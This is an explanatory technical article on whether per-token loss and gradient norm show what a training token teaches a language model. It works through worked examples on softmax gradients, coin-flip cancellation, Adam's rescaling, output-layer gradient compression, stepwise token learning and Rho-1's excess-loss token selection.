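# Can per-token loss and gradient size reveal what a training token teaches?

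## What does it mean for a training token to teach something?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are mostly words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and line breaks. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities.

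A model can learn a surprising amount by predicting the next token. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives two examples. Predicting the last token of "The square root of 4 is 2" well takes some arithmetic, and predicting "flowers" at the end of a sentence that lists roses, dahlias and peonies takes knowing what kind of thing they are. So some tokens clearly teach something, but it is much less clear which ones do and how much.

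Researchers often try to tell what a training token teaches from its loss and the size of its gradient. The loss measures how badly the model predicted the token, and the gradient's size measures how strongly that one prediction pushes on the parameters. Researchers usually take a large value of either to mean that the token matters. Whether they are right depends partly on the mathematics of training and partly on what "matters" means, since people use the word in several senses.

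### Loss and gradient at one position

A half-trained model might assign each token in the sentence "The kettle boiled, so she made tea." the probability below, given the tokens before it. The numbers are invented.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | kettle | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| The kettle | boiled | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The kettle boiled | , | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| The kettle boiled, | so | 0.10 | 2.30 |
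| The kettle boiled, so | she | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| The kettle boiled, so she | made | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| The kettle boiled, so she made | tea | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| The kettle boiled, so she made tea | . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The last column is the per-token loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is also called cross-entropy loss or surprisal. The loss is zero when the model predicts the token with certainty, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

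The loss of the whole text is the sum of these numbers, 17.61, or their average, 2.20. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) use the sum in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* and note that many people use the average. Either way, the loss is made up entirely of the tokens' losses, so we can ask what share comes from one token. "Kettle" accounts for 39% of the loss here, though hardly anyone could have guessed the word from "The".

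To get the gradient, pick one parameter and raise it very slightly. The loss at, say, "tea" goes up or down a little, and the rate at which it does so is the derivative of that loss with respect to that parameter. The list of these derivatives for every parameter is the per-token gradient, a vector with as many entries as the model has parameters. It has a direction (which parameters to change, and which way) and a length, the gradient norm. A training step averages the gradients g₁, g₂, … of the T tokens in the batch and moves the parameters θ a small distance the opposite way:

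θ_new = θ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T) / T

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that the researcher chooses. Real training runs usually put a more elaborate rule on top of this, but gradients remain its raw material.

A token type is an item in the vocabulary, such as the comma, while a token occurrence is a comma at a particular place in a text. Each occurrence has its own loss and gradient, so a figure for a type is an average over occurrences that may have little in common. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* that line breaks, punctuation and numerals appear many times in a single answer and may have high loss only in particular contexts.

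### Other kinds of training, other per-token signals

All of this applies to pretraining and to fine-tuning on fixed texts. Two other common forms of training use a different signal for each token, so "high loss" does not mean the same thing across forms of training.

In on-policy distillation, a smaller "student" model writes an answer and a stronger "teacher" model supplies the target at every token. *TIP* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard loss as the KL divergence between the student's predicted distribution P_S and the teacher's P_T, averaged over positions. At each position, the divergence is the sum of P_S(v) · log(P_S(v)/P_T(v)) over all vocabulary items v. Unlike the pretraining loss, which measures surprise, this loss measures how much the two models disagree. If both models give "kettle" one chance in a thousand and also match on all the alternatives, the loss at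 that position is zero. If the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.40 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the log ratio on that token is 3.0.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* gives an example in which a student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The correct answer was zero because ice melts. The teacher model, which solves the problem correctly, gave high penalties to the tokens that began the phrases where the student went wrong. It gave no penalty to the wrong final answer, because the reasoning before it made that answer predictable even to the teacher. A reader might well pick the final answer as the most important token in the wrong solution, but its per-token loss is close to zero.

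Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses even less information. The model writes several answers to a question, and a checker marks each one right or wrong. *GMTS* (Lv, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) writes the gradient at one token as a coefficient times the gradient of that token's log-probability. The coefficient is roughly the answer's advantage, provided the model has changed little since it wrote the answer and we leave out the optional penalty for drifting from a reference model. The advantage is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer out of four is right, its advantage is about +1.7 and each wrong answer's is about −0.6. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, including punctuation. If all four answers are right, the advantage is zero and no token gets any gradient from the reward.

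### Three meanings of "this token matters"

The claim that the token "Wait" matters to how a model reasons could mean at least three things, and each has its own test.

The claim that a token such as "Wait" teaches something could be about its role as a prediction target. The test is to set the token's loss term to zero, leave the word in the text, train again, and compare the two models. Grosse and colleagues define the erasure of a target token this way, but they estimate the result instead of retraining. Jiang and colleagues trained with and without the gradients of a chosen set of tokens, including "So" and "Wait".

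It could be a claim about the context role, which is what "Wait" contributes as an input when the model predicts later tokens. To test this, we would change the word where it appears as input, keep the rest of the training the same, and train again. This is harder to do cleanly because whatever replaces the word is also an input, so no replacement is neutral. Grosse and colleagues replaced the token's input vector with zeros and said that they had found no satisfying formulation.

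Or it could be a claim about the output role, which is how "Wait" affects the finished model's answers when the model itself writes it. Jiang and colleagues tested this without retraining by setting the token's probability to zero at every step of generation and measuring the change in accuracy.

A token can matter a lot in one of these roles and little or not at all in another. For example, in some training texts someone might make a slip in a calculation, write "Wait", and then fix it. If the loss on "Wait" is set to zero, these texts no longer train the model to write the word, but they still train it to write a correction after the word. If "Wait" is later put into the model's context, the model may well start checking its work. Here the token had no target role but a large context role. If a model is instead trained on the full texts and then forbidden to write "Wait", it may write "Hold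 on" and lose no accuracy. The output role of "Wait" is then negligible, although both training roles were real. Conversely, a model may depend on "Wait" in its answers but have learned to use it in pretraining, so the token has almost no loss in later fine-tuning.

There is some evidence that a token's roles as input and as target separate in real models. Grosse and colleagues looked at a 52-billion-parameter model completing "Water is composed of" with "hydrogen and oxygen", and at a training passage that contained the same statement. They estimated that "water" had the largest effect as an input and "hydrogen" had the largest as a target. A simpler method, which splits the passage's gradient by position, assigned high influence to the word "of". This is partly because the model predicts "hydrogen" at the position of "of", so the update is counted there. But correcting for that offset would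 not be enough, because the gradient at any position also depends on activations that carry information from all the earlier tokens and on signals that come back from later ones. If a model gathers information about a whole clause at its comma, as Grosse and colleagues suggest it might, the comma can show a large influence even if removing another token would change more.

### The case for reading gradients as evidence

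Gradient descent changes parameters by subtracting gradients, so whatever a model learned in training came through gradients. Many training runs also shrink all parameters slightly at each step, but that does not depend on the text. If a token's own loss had zero gradient at every step, the token had no effect as a prediction target. Setting its loss term to zero and retraining from the same starting point with the same random choices would produce exactly the same model. If two tokens both have nonzero gradients, the one with the larger gradient pushed the parameters further.

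The argument can be made sharper. Consider any other text, with loss L* and gradient g*. After one small training step, the part of the change in L* that comes from token t is proportional to the dot product of g* and g_t, and a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths:

|effect of token t on L*| ≤ η · ‖g*‖ · ‖g_t‖

The division by T is the same for every token, and the factor ‖g*‖ does not depend on the training token, so ranking tokens by gradient norm ranks them by the most they could have changed the model's performance on anything else in that step. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proved this for whole training examples in classification. The proof does not depend on the examples being images, and a token's loss term enters the update in the same way as an example's.

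It also had some practical success. Paul and colleagues scored each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, by the length of the gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, which closely approximates the gradient norm. They measured this a few epochs into training (an epoch is one pass through the data) and averaged it over ten runs. Training on only the higher-scoring half of the dataset slightly improved accuracy on new pictures.

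Work on language models has adopted the idea, often as a premise. *BERT on a Data Diet* (2022), which applied the same scores to text classification, describes the method as assuming that a sample's expected impact on the weights denotes its importance. Lv and colleagues use an approximation to gradient size to decide which tokens to train on in reinforcement learning, and call the result a measure of token importance. However, "gradient magnitude" can refer to different quantities in different papers. *TokenSeek* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses gradients to quantify how much each token contributes to fine-tuning, but it takes the gradient of the text's loss with respect to the activations at the token's position. Since a model of this kind predicts each token from the positions before it, a token's score reflects the losses of the tokens after it, and so is closer to measuring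 the token's role as context than its role as a target.

### Two gaps

The inequality above gives an upper bound, and a token's actual effect can be far smaller. Two gradients of equal length that point in opposite directions sum to zero. Paul and colleagues note in a footnote that a small score guarantees a small influence within a step, but examples with large scores may have gradients that cancel. Even when nothing cancels, a gradient's length doesn't show what changed in the model. A gradient of a given length could improve the model's arithmetic or its use of commas.

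Xu and colleagues calculate what weight each token should get to reduce the overall loss L as much as possible in one step, under simplifying assumptions that include ignoring interactions between tokens. The best achievable reduction from token t is proportional to φ²/M, where φ is the dot product of the overall gradient with the token's average gradient, and M is the average squared length of the token's gradient. Doubling the token's gradient quadruples both φ² and M, so the ratio doesn't change. With ideal weights, the reduction therefore depends on how well and how consistently the gradient points in a useful direction. Ordinary training does not use ideal weights, so a longer gradient does move the model more, but it can do so in a direction that doesn't help.

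The other gap is between a single step and the whole of training. A gradient is computed at particular parameter values, and every step changes them. Paul and colleagues derive their bound for a single step and call the extension to many steps complicated, because each example's effect on the network changes as the network does. This seriously limits what gradients measured on a finished model can show. In the kettle sentence, "tea" has a low loss, plausibly because earlier occurrences of "made tea" had high losses and the model learned from them. A token with a small gradient at the end of training may therefore have taught the model a great deal at the start. If a token's gradient stays large throughout training, the model may never have learned to predict it.

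Other methods address these gaps more directly. An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if certain training data were added or removed, so it accounts for a gradient's direction as well as its length. Ablation removes something and measures what changes. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses ablation to define the influence of a token in a trained model's context. Probing trains a small model, usually a linear one, to read a property from a network's internal activations. It can show that the information is present, but not which training tokens put it there.

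## What determines how large a token's loss and gradient are?

A token's loss depends only on the probability the model gave it. Its gradient also depends on which other tokens the model expected and on the network's weights and activations. The optimizer then combines the gradients of many tokens into one update, and a token with a large gradient may contribute very little to it.

### The gradient at the logits

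The last layer of a language model computes a score, or logit, for every item in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

If y is the token that actually comes next, its loss is

−log p_y = log Σ_u exp(z_u) − z_y

Raising one logit z_v increases the first term at a rate of exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u), which is p_v. The second term changes only if v is the actual token, and then it lowers the loss at a rate of 1. So the loss's derivative with respect to z_v is p_v for every token that didn't come next and p_y − 1 for the one that did. The gradient at the logits is therefore the vector of predicted probabilities minus a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the actual token and 0 everywhere else.

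Suppose that after "she made" the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.60, "coffee" 0.30 and "toast" 0.10, and the next token is "tea". The gradient with respect to the logits is −0.40 for "tea", +0.30 for "coffee" and +0.10 for "toast". Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit of "tea" and lowers the other two, with "coffee" lowered three times as much as "toast".

If p is the probability of the actual token, the length of this vector is

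√( (1 − p)² + the sum of p_v² over all other tokens )

The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p. Their squares add up to the most, (1 − p)², when the model puts everything on a single wrong token. They add up to the least, (1 − p)²/(N − 1), when it spreads its guesses evenly over all N − 1 wrong tokens in a vocabulary of N. The norm therefore lies within these bounds:

(1 − p) · √(N/(N − 1)) ≤ ‖gradient at the logits‖ ≤ √2 · (1 − p)

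Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove both bounds for reinforcement learning in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*. In that setting, the token's coefficient multiplies all three terms. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the square root on the left is about 1.00001, so the lower bound is almost exactly 1 − p.

| Probability of the actual token | Loss | Smallest possible norm | Largest possible norm |
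|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.707 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.900 | 1.273 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | 0.999 | 1.413 |

As a token's probability falls, its loss grows without limit, but the norm of its gradient at the logits levels off. Lowering the probability from 0.1 to 0.001 triples the loss but raises the norm by only 11%. At a probability of one in a million, the loss is 13.8, while the norm can't exceed 1.414. A few very improbable tokens, such as typos, can therefore make up much of a text's loss but a much smaller share of its gradient at the logits.

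Loss and gradient norm can rank tokens in opposite orders. If the model gives a token probability 0.4 and puts the other 0.6 on a single alternative, the token's loss is 0.92 and its norm is 0.85. If the model gives a token probability 0.2 and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of alternatives, the loss is higher, at 1.61, but the norm is lower, at 0.80.

A token's loss and gradient size both approach zero as the probability the model assigns to it approaches 1, although raising that probability from 0.99 to 0.999 takes as large a change in log-odds as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91.

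### From the logits to the parameters

Backpropagation carries the logit gradient back through the network, and every layer changes its size. The output layer is a matrix W with one row per vocabulary item, and it multiplies the hidden state h, the activation vector the rest of the network produces at that position, to give the logits. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient for each vocabulary item's row as that item's entry in the logit gradient times h. The gradient for the whole matrix therefore has norm ‖logit gradient‖ · ‖h‖. If two tokens have the same logit gradient but one has a hidden state twice as long, its gradient in this layer is also twice as long.

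The layers below receive Wᵀ times the logit gradient, which works out as

Σ_v p_v w_v − w_y

where w_v is the row of W for token v. This is the average row under the model's prediction minus the row of the token that came next. If the model expected "big", the text says "large", and the two rows are nearly the same, very little goes back, however high the loss. Each earlier layer then multiplies the signal by its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. The gradient for a layer's weights also depends on the activations that entered it.

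The scale of the weights also affects gradient size, even when it doesn't change the model's predictions. Suppose we double every entry of W and halve h. The logits, the loss and the logit gradient stay the same, but the gradient for W halves and the gradient at h doubles. So a parameter-gradient norm partly reflects how the network represents its predictions.

Yang and colleagues extend their bounds to the inner layers by assuming fixed limits on how much each layer can stretch or shrink a signal. The upper bound still holds there, but the lower bound does not hold in general, because W has far more rows than columns and multiplying by its transpose turns some nonzero logit gradients into zero. The gradient over all parameters still has a lower bound if the output layer doesn't share its weights with the input embeddings, since the output layer's gradient alone has size ‖h‖ times that of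 the logit gradient. *ProFit* (2026), which covers fine-tuning on fixed texts, also uses a lower bound. Its multiplier is the smallest factor by which the full Jacobian can scale a vector, which can't be determined from the loss.

In practice, tokens with low probability usually have large gradients. Yang and colleagues found that the gradient norm over all parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model was roughly proportional to 1 − p. In *ConfPO*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and found a strong negative rank correlation between a token's log-probability and its gradient norm. Most tokens had small gradients and a few had very large ones. Loss and gradient norm are therefore hardly independent evidence, because selecting tokens by gradient norm mostly selects tokens to which the model gave low probability.

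### A coin flip

Suppose that in a corpus, "heads" follows "The coin landed on" half the time and "tails" follows it the other half. The best possible prediction gives each word a probability of 0.5.

A model that has learned to predict a fair coin gives "heads" and "tails" a probability of 0.5 each. When "heads" comes next, the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. The gradient with respect to the "heads" and "tails" logits is (−0.5, +0.5), and its norm is √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.707. When "tails" comes next, the loss and the norm are the same, but the gradient is (+0.5, −0.5), so the two gradients average to (0, 0). The parameter gradients also cancel exactly, because the preceding text is the same in both cases and therefore so are the hidden state and all the Jacobians. The model has nothing left to learn about this coin, but each flip will keep producing the same loss and gradient norm throughout training.

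It is instructive to see what happens when the model is wrong about the coin:

| Predicted chance of "heads" | Average loss | Average of the two norms | Norm of the average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.707 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.714 | 0.707 | 0.141 |
| 0.90 | 1.204 | 0.707 | 0.566 |
| 0.99 | 2.308 | 0.707 | 0.693 |

The average per-token gradient norm is 0.707 in every row. If the model predicts "heads" with probability p, the norms for heads and tails are √2 · (1 − p) and √2 · p, which always add up to √2. A badly wrong model and a perfect one therefore have the same average norm. The average loss distinguishes them, but only because we know that a perfect model would score 0.693. For real text, we usually don't know the lowest achievable average loss.

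Glentis and colleagues prove a general version. The expected gradient for token v's output row is (p_v − q_v) · h, where q_v is the token's true probability in the given context, and the gradient's variance is q_v(1 − q_v) · ‖h‖². As the prediction becomes correct, the expected gradient shrinks to zero, but the variance doesn't, because q_v(1 − q_v) depends on the text and training can't change it. A single gradient combines the expected gradient with random variation, and we can't directly separate them because a long passage of real text usually has just one recorded continuation.

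Real contexts also rarely repeat word for word, so gradients cancel across contexts that are only similar, and they cancel less completely than in the example.

### From many gradients to one update

Cancellation is not confined to coin flips. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured it in models of 14 million to 472 million parameters. They compared how much the average loss changed over a stretch of training with how much the losses of individual tokens changed, ignoring sign. Their measure of interference is

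D = 1 − |sum of the tokens' loss changes| / sum of their absolute values

D is 0 if every token's loss moves in the same direction, and 1 if the improvements and setbacks balance exactly. When progress slowed abruptly early in training, D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, while the average size of a token's loss change fell only from 0.75 to 0.5. The change in overall loss is the average size times 1 − D, so it fell from 0.375 to 0.025. Cancellation accounts for a factor of ten in that fifteenfold drop. The per-token gradients, estimated with a proxy that takes less compute, opposed one another strongly from the start of training. When D is 0.95, 95% of the movement in individual losses cancels out, and gradient norms can't show which tokens contributed to the remaining 5%.

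Gradient size also depends on token frequency, because a token type's row in the output layer collects gradients from all its occurrences. Glentis and colleagues trained a 130-million-parameter model on batches of about half a million tokens and measured the gradient for each row. They found that frequent types had larger gradients, and proved that early in training the expected squared length of a row's gradient is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. By that rule, a token type that is 100 times as common would have a gradient about ten times as long. The loss, however, was highest for the rarest tenth of the vocabulary. A single occurrence of a rare token produces a large loss and a large gradient, but the token occurs so rarely that its row's total gradient is still small. Ranking tokens by gradient size can therefore give opposite results for single occurrences and for token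 types.

Averaging over sequence length also changes a token's weight. If the training code averages the loss within each answer and then across answers, a token in a 10-token answer counts for 1/10 of its answer and a token in a 1,000-token answer for 1/1,000. If their gradients are otherwise identical, the first token moves the model 100 times as far. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, originally averaged this way. Yang and colleagues dropped this per-answer averaging because it favours short responses, and averaged over all the tokens in a batch instead. The gradient that Yoon and colleagues give for SimPO, a method for training on preferences, contains the same division by length.

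### Adam's rescaling

The update so far has been stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every parameter: m, of its recent gradients, and v, of their squares. It changes the parameter by

−η · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant. If every gradient in the run were ten times as large, m and √v would both be ten times as large and the update would be practically the same. What counts is how consistent a parameter's gradient is. With the usual settings, a parameter whose gradient is 0.001 at every step moves by the full η each time. A parameter whose gradient alternates between +1 and −1 moves about a twentieth as far per step, back and forth, although its gradient is a thousand times as large.

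Glentis and colleagues found that Adam largely evened out the updates to the output rows of frequent and rare tokens. Ordinary SGD broke down at learning rates much above 0.5, but when they capped both the gradients of individual output rows and the updates of whole layers, they could raise the learning rate to 300 for a 1-billion-parameter model. Its validation loss fell from 3.95 to 2.60, compared with 2.51 with Adam. The largest raw gradients had been hindering learning. Neither cap was enough alone, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of frequent tokens from that of sudden spikes across layers.

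Researchers disagree about how much token frequency explains Adam's advantage over SGD. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) summarises the best-known account, in which SGD makes slow progress on rare tokens and Adam does not. But Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, found the same imbalance in small and large batches, and SGD had no apparent trouble with it when batches were small. With large batches, SGD did worse than Adam on common tokens as well as rare ones. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) reports a gap even without a skewed or large vocabulary. Frequency clearly affects raw gradient sizes, but it probably isn't the only reason rescaling them helps.

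Adam's rescaling can also introduce an error. If a token appears in one batch out of every 100, its logit gets a small positive gradient in the other 99 and moves down slightly each time. When the token appears, the logit gets a large negative gradient and moves up. Under SGD, these pushes balance when the predicted probability equals the token's frequency. Under Adam, v jumps when the token appears, so Adam divides the large upward push by a large number. As v then decays, Adam divides the small downward pushes by smaller and smaller numbers. The predicted probability therefore settles below the token's frequency.

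Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, works this out for a simplified Adam without momentum and a token that arrives at regular intervals. For long intervals, the ratio of predicted probability to true frequency approaches

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)), with κ = (1 − β₂) · N

N is the number of batches between appearances, and β₂ sets how slowly v decays. With β₂ = 0.95, a common choice, the token in the example has κ = 5, and its predicted probability settles at about 22% of its true frequency. The learning rate does not affect this. In a small language model trained on synthetic data with full Adam and random arrivals, the predicted probability of rare tokens was about 7% of their true frequency (geometric mean). Raising β₂ to 0.999 removed nearly all of the shortfall. In pretraining with millions of tokens per batch, only extremely rare tokens would have a κ above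 1, but in small-batch fine-tuning much of the vocabulary could. Nobody has yet shown the effect in a large model.

### What gets back through the output layer

The logit gradient has one entry per vocabulary item, often 50,000 or more, while the hidden state may have only a few thousand entries. Multiplying the logit gradient by Wᵀ reduces it to the size of the hidden state and removes the part that is perpendicular to every column of W. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) found that this part had 95–99% of the logit gradient's norm in five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

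The lost and surviving parts of the gradient are perpendicular, so the lengths combine by Pythagoras's theorem. If the lost part has 95% of the original length, the surviving part has √(1 − 0.95²), or 31%, rather than 5%. If the lost part has 99%, the surviving part has 14%, rather than 1%. This agrees with their other measurement, that the cosine between the original gradient and its surviving part was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. The compression is still severe, so the logit gradient's norm is a rather poor measure of the size of the signal that reaches the rest of the network.

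Godey and Artzi argue that the compression seriously slows training. They trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters with the same internal layers, but restricted the output layer to between 32 and 4,096 independent directions. The least restricted model reached the most restricted model's final loss with about a sixteenth as much training. They also trained models on an artificial language in which each sequence repeats a single random symbol. The models learned it easily when the vocabulary was small but failed when it was large.

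Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, points out that restricting the output layer also limits what the model can predict, so the first experiment can't isolate the effect of restricting the gradient passed back through it. In a model of 2.26 million parameters, he halved the number of directions in that gradient without changing the predictions or the output layer's own update, and validation loss rose by 0.06. It rose by 0.18 when he restricted the output layer itself to half as many directions. The part of the gradient that never reaches the hidden state still trains the output layer. Removing it from that layer's update raised the loss of a smaller model by 0.63.

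A simpler problem with the artificial language is that its occurrence counts include repeats within a sequence. Godey and Artzi count about 300 occurrences of each symbol at the largest vocabulary, but every sequence repeats its symbol 64 times, so the model sees only about five separate sequences per symbol. Murugan trained a simple model on a similar task with 128 counted occurrences per symbol. It reached 100% accuracy when these came from 128 separate sequences, but only 27% when they came from two sequences with 64 each. In that model, the repeats added loss terms and gradients but no new information.

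Murugan also tested whether the surviving share of the gradient norm predicts how well a model learns. Across 894 checkpoints from 37 experimental conditions, adding it to basic predictors such as current loss and learning rate reduced the error in predicting final loss by 8.2%. The uncertainty interval ran from a 23% reduction to a 3.4% increase, so it may not have helped. His models are far smaller than Godey and Artzi's, and a real bottleneck might appear only in larger models. But the evidence so far that losing gradient norm impairs learning comes from experiments with other plausible explanations.

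### What the two numbers measure

The loss measures only the model's surprise at this occurrence, whatever caused it.

A token's gradient norm measures how quickly the model could improve at predicting that same occurrence of the token. One small SGD step of size η on the token alone would lower its loss by about η · ‖g‖², where g is the token's gradient. The upper bound on a token's effect is certain to be reached only in this case, where the model is tested on the training token itself. The same step can make other predictions worse. In the coin example, a small step of size η directly on the logits after "heads" lowers the loss on "heads" by about 0.5η and raises the loss on "tails" by the same amount.

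## When does high loss mark something being learned, and when does it mark noise?

Suppose a training corpus contains the sentences "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "My locker number starts with 7". A half-trained model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.1 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other cities. It also gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. Both tokens then have a loss of 2.30 and a gradient norm of 0.95 at the logits. More training could bring the loss on "Canberra" close to zero, but other text wouldn't help the model predict the first digit of a stranger's locker number.

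### Reducible and irreducible loss

Let q be the true probabilities of the next token in some context, and p the model's predictions. The average loss in that context is

average loss = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The first term, H(q) = −Σ_v q_v · log q_v, is the entropy of the true distribution. This is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have. The second term, the KL divergence of p from q, is the reducible loss, and it falls to zero as p approaches q. For the model that gave a fair coin a 90% chance of heads, the average loss of 1.204 was 0.693 irreducible and 0.511 reducible.

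We can split the loss of a single occurrence of token y the same way:

−log p_y = −log q_y + log(q_y / p_y)

Measuring the loss gives only the left-hand side. Since we don't know q_y, a loss of 2.30 could be all reducible, all irreducible or any mixture. The gradient norm doesn't distinguish these cases either, as the coin flips showed.

The split also depends on what the model can learn. The last digit of a long multiplication has only one correct value, but it may be as unpredictable as a locker number for a model that can't multiply. A model that sees the locker sentence often enough can memorise the 7. In practice, we can treat the irreducible loss as the loss that would remain after training on plenty of other text from the same source. We can estimate it by tracking the token's loss over time or by measuring a second model's loss on the same token.

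### Following one token through training

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. At successive checkpoints, they recorded the loss of every token in a fixed validation set held out of training. They released the loss trajectories of one million tokens.

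After an early transient, the average loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. Individual tokens behaved quite differently. A typical token's loss stayed on a high plateau, dropped within a limited stretch of training, and then settled on a lower plateau. Wang and colleagues fitted each trajectory with an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid:

loss at step a ≈ ℓ_post + Δ · (1 − σ(λ(a − τ))), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

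ℓ_post is the final plateau, Δ is the size of the drop, and τ, the "learning time", is the midpoint of the drop. λ sets how abrupt the drop is, so the middle 80% of it takes about 4.4/λ steps.

The average loss looks smooth because the losses on different tokens drop at different times, many early and progressively fewer later. If the losses on 1,000 tokens each drop by 2 at scattered times, the average falls in steps of 0.002, too small to notice on a graph. When Wang and colleagues lined up the drops by their midpoints, the shapes were very similar. They could reconstruct the slope of the overall loss curve from one shared shape and the distribution of learning times.

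That reconstruction is only weak evidence that the model learns individual tokens in steps, since any reasonably good set of fitted curves would add up to about the right total. The trajectories are better evidence, although they are noisy and the published examples were ones with a clear signal. The same token's loss also fell at about the same time in runs with different random seeds, so the drops are probably not accidents of one run. Loss tended to drop early for frequent tokens and for tokens that the model could predict from a short stretch of preceding text.

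Wang and colleagues tested their account by training a small model on arithmetic modulo 23, with expressions of ten different lengths. They computed the loss only on the answer. Each expression determines its answer, so the irreducible loss is zero, and guessing evenly among the 23 possible answers gives a loss of log 23, or about 3.14. Losses on individual answers generally fell from about this level to near zero in a fairly sharp step, earlier for short expressions than for long ones. When all lengths were equally common, the average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. The shape of the average curve therefore depended on the mix of difficulties, as their account predicts.

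The arithmetic task also shows why a persistently high loss is poor evidence of noise. A problem that the model will solve at step 300,000 can still have the loss of a random guess at step 100,000. Wang and colleagues took problems that the model had not learned by step 400,000 and replaced their answers with random wrong ones. They then trained earlier checkpoints for another 10,000 steps, with these corrupted problems as 5% of the data. The validation loss was almost the same as with the correct answers, so at that stage the correct answers to these very hard problems helped the model little more than random ones.

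### Loss level and loss change

A token's loss measures how badly the model currently predicts it. High loss can come from a fact the model is about to learn, a problem far beyond it, or a random number. If the loss later falls a lot and stays down, at least some of the original loss was reducible, provided the model hasn't simply memorised the text.

A rise in loss is harder to interpret. When a model that expected heads 90% of the time learns that the coin is fair, its loss on "heads" rises from 0.11 to 0.69, even though its predictions have improved.

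Even a clear fall in a token's loss doesn't show which training tokens caused it. Wang and colleagues' validation tokens were not in the training set, so the model learned to predict them entirely from other tokens. The loss on "Canberra" could fall because of an encyclopedia article, a hundred news reports, or many sentences that named other countries' capitals. If "Canberra" was a training target, its own gradient may have contributed too, but the loss trajectory can't show how much.

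Learning times can still help to choose training data. Wang and colleagues used a first run to find texts with many tokens whose loss was due to drop between steps 2,000 and 3,800, then gave those texts more weight during those steps. Validation loss fell 11% faster. In the arithmetic task, they moved 10 percentage points of the sampling probability to problems the model was about to learn, and it reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. Problems much further ahead gave little or no benefit. These experiments are stronger evidence than the trajectories because they intervened on training. But they reweighted whole texts or problems, which changes the tokens' influence as context for later predictions as well as their influence as prediction targets.

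### Excess loss and Rho-1

Tracking a token's loss during training can show that the loss was reducible, but only after it has fallen. A second model that has already learned the relevant material can reveal this sooner. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *RHO-1* to choose individual tokens for language-model training.

They first looked at trajectories themselves. They trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion more tokens of mathematical web pages, and measured its loss on about 320,000 validation tokens after every billion. They then fitted a straight line to each token's losses and sorted the tokens into four groups:

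| Group | Change along the fitted line | Final loss | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| High to low | Falls by more than 0.2 | Any | 26% |
| Low to high | Rises by more than 0.2 | Any | 12% |
| Low throughout | 0.2 or less either way | At or below average | 51% |
| High throughout | 0.2 or less either way | Above average | 11% |

The names are loose, since a token whose loss falls from 0.5 to 0.2 counts as "high to low". Lin and colleagues suggest that tokens whose loss stays high throughout are probably unpredictable by nature. Some may be, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the loss on others might have dropped in a longer run.

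To select tokens, Lin and colleagues train a reference model on a small, high-quality dataset and compute

excess loss of a token = current model's loss − reference model's loss

In each batch, they keep the loss terms of the 60% or 70% of tokens with the highest excess loss and drop the rest. Every token stays in the text as context. For the two tokens from the start of this section, the calculation might be:

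| Token | Model's probability | Model's loss | Reference probability | Reference loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.08 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 |

The method would very likely keep "Canberra" and drop "7". Selection by loss or by gradient norm at the logits could not separate them.

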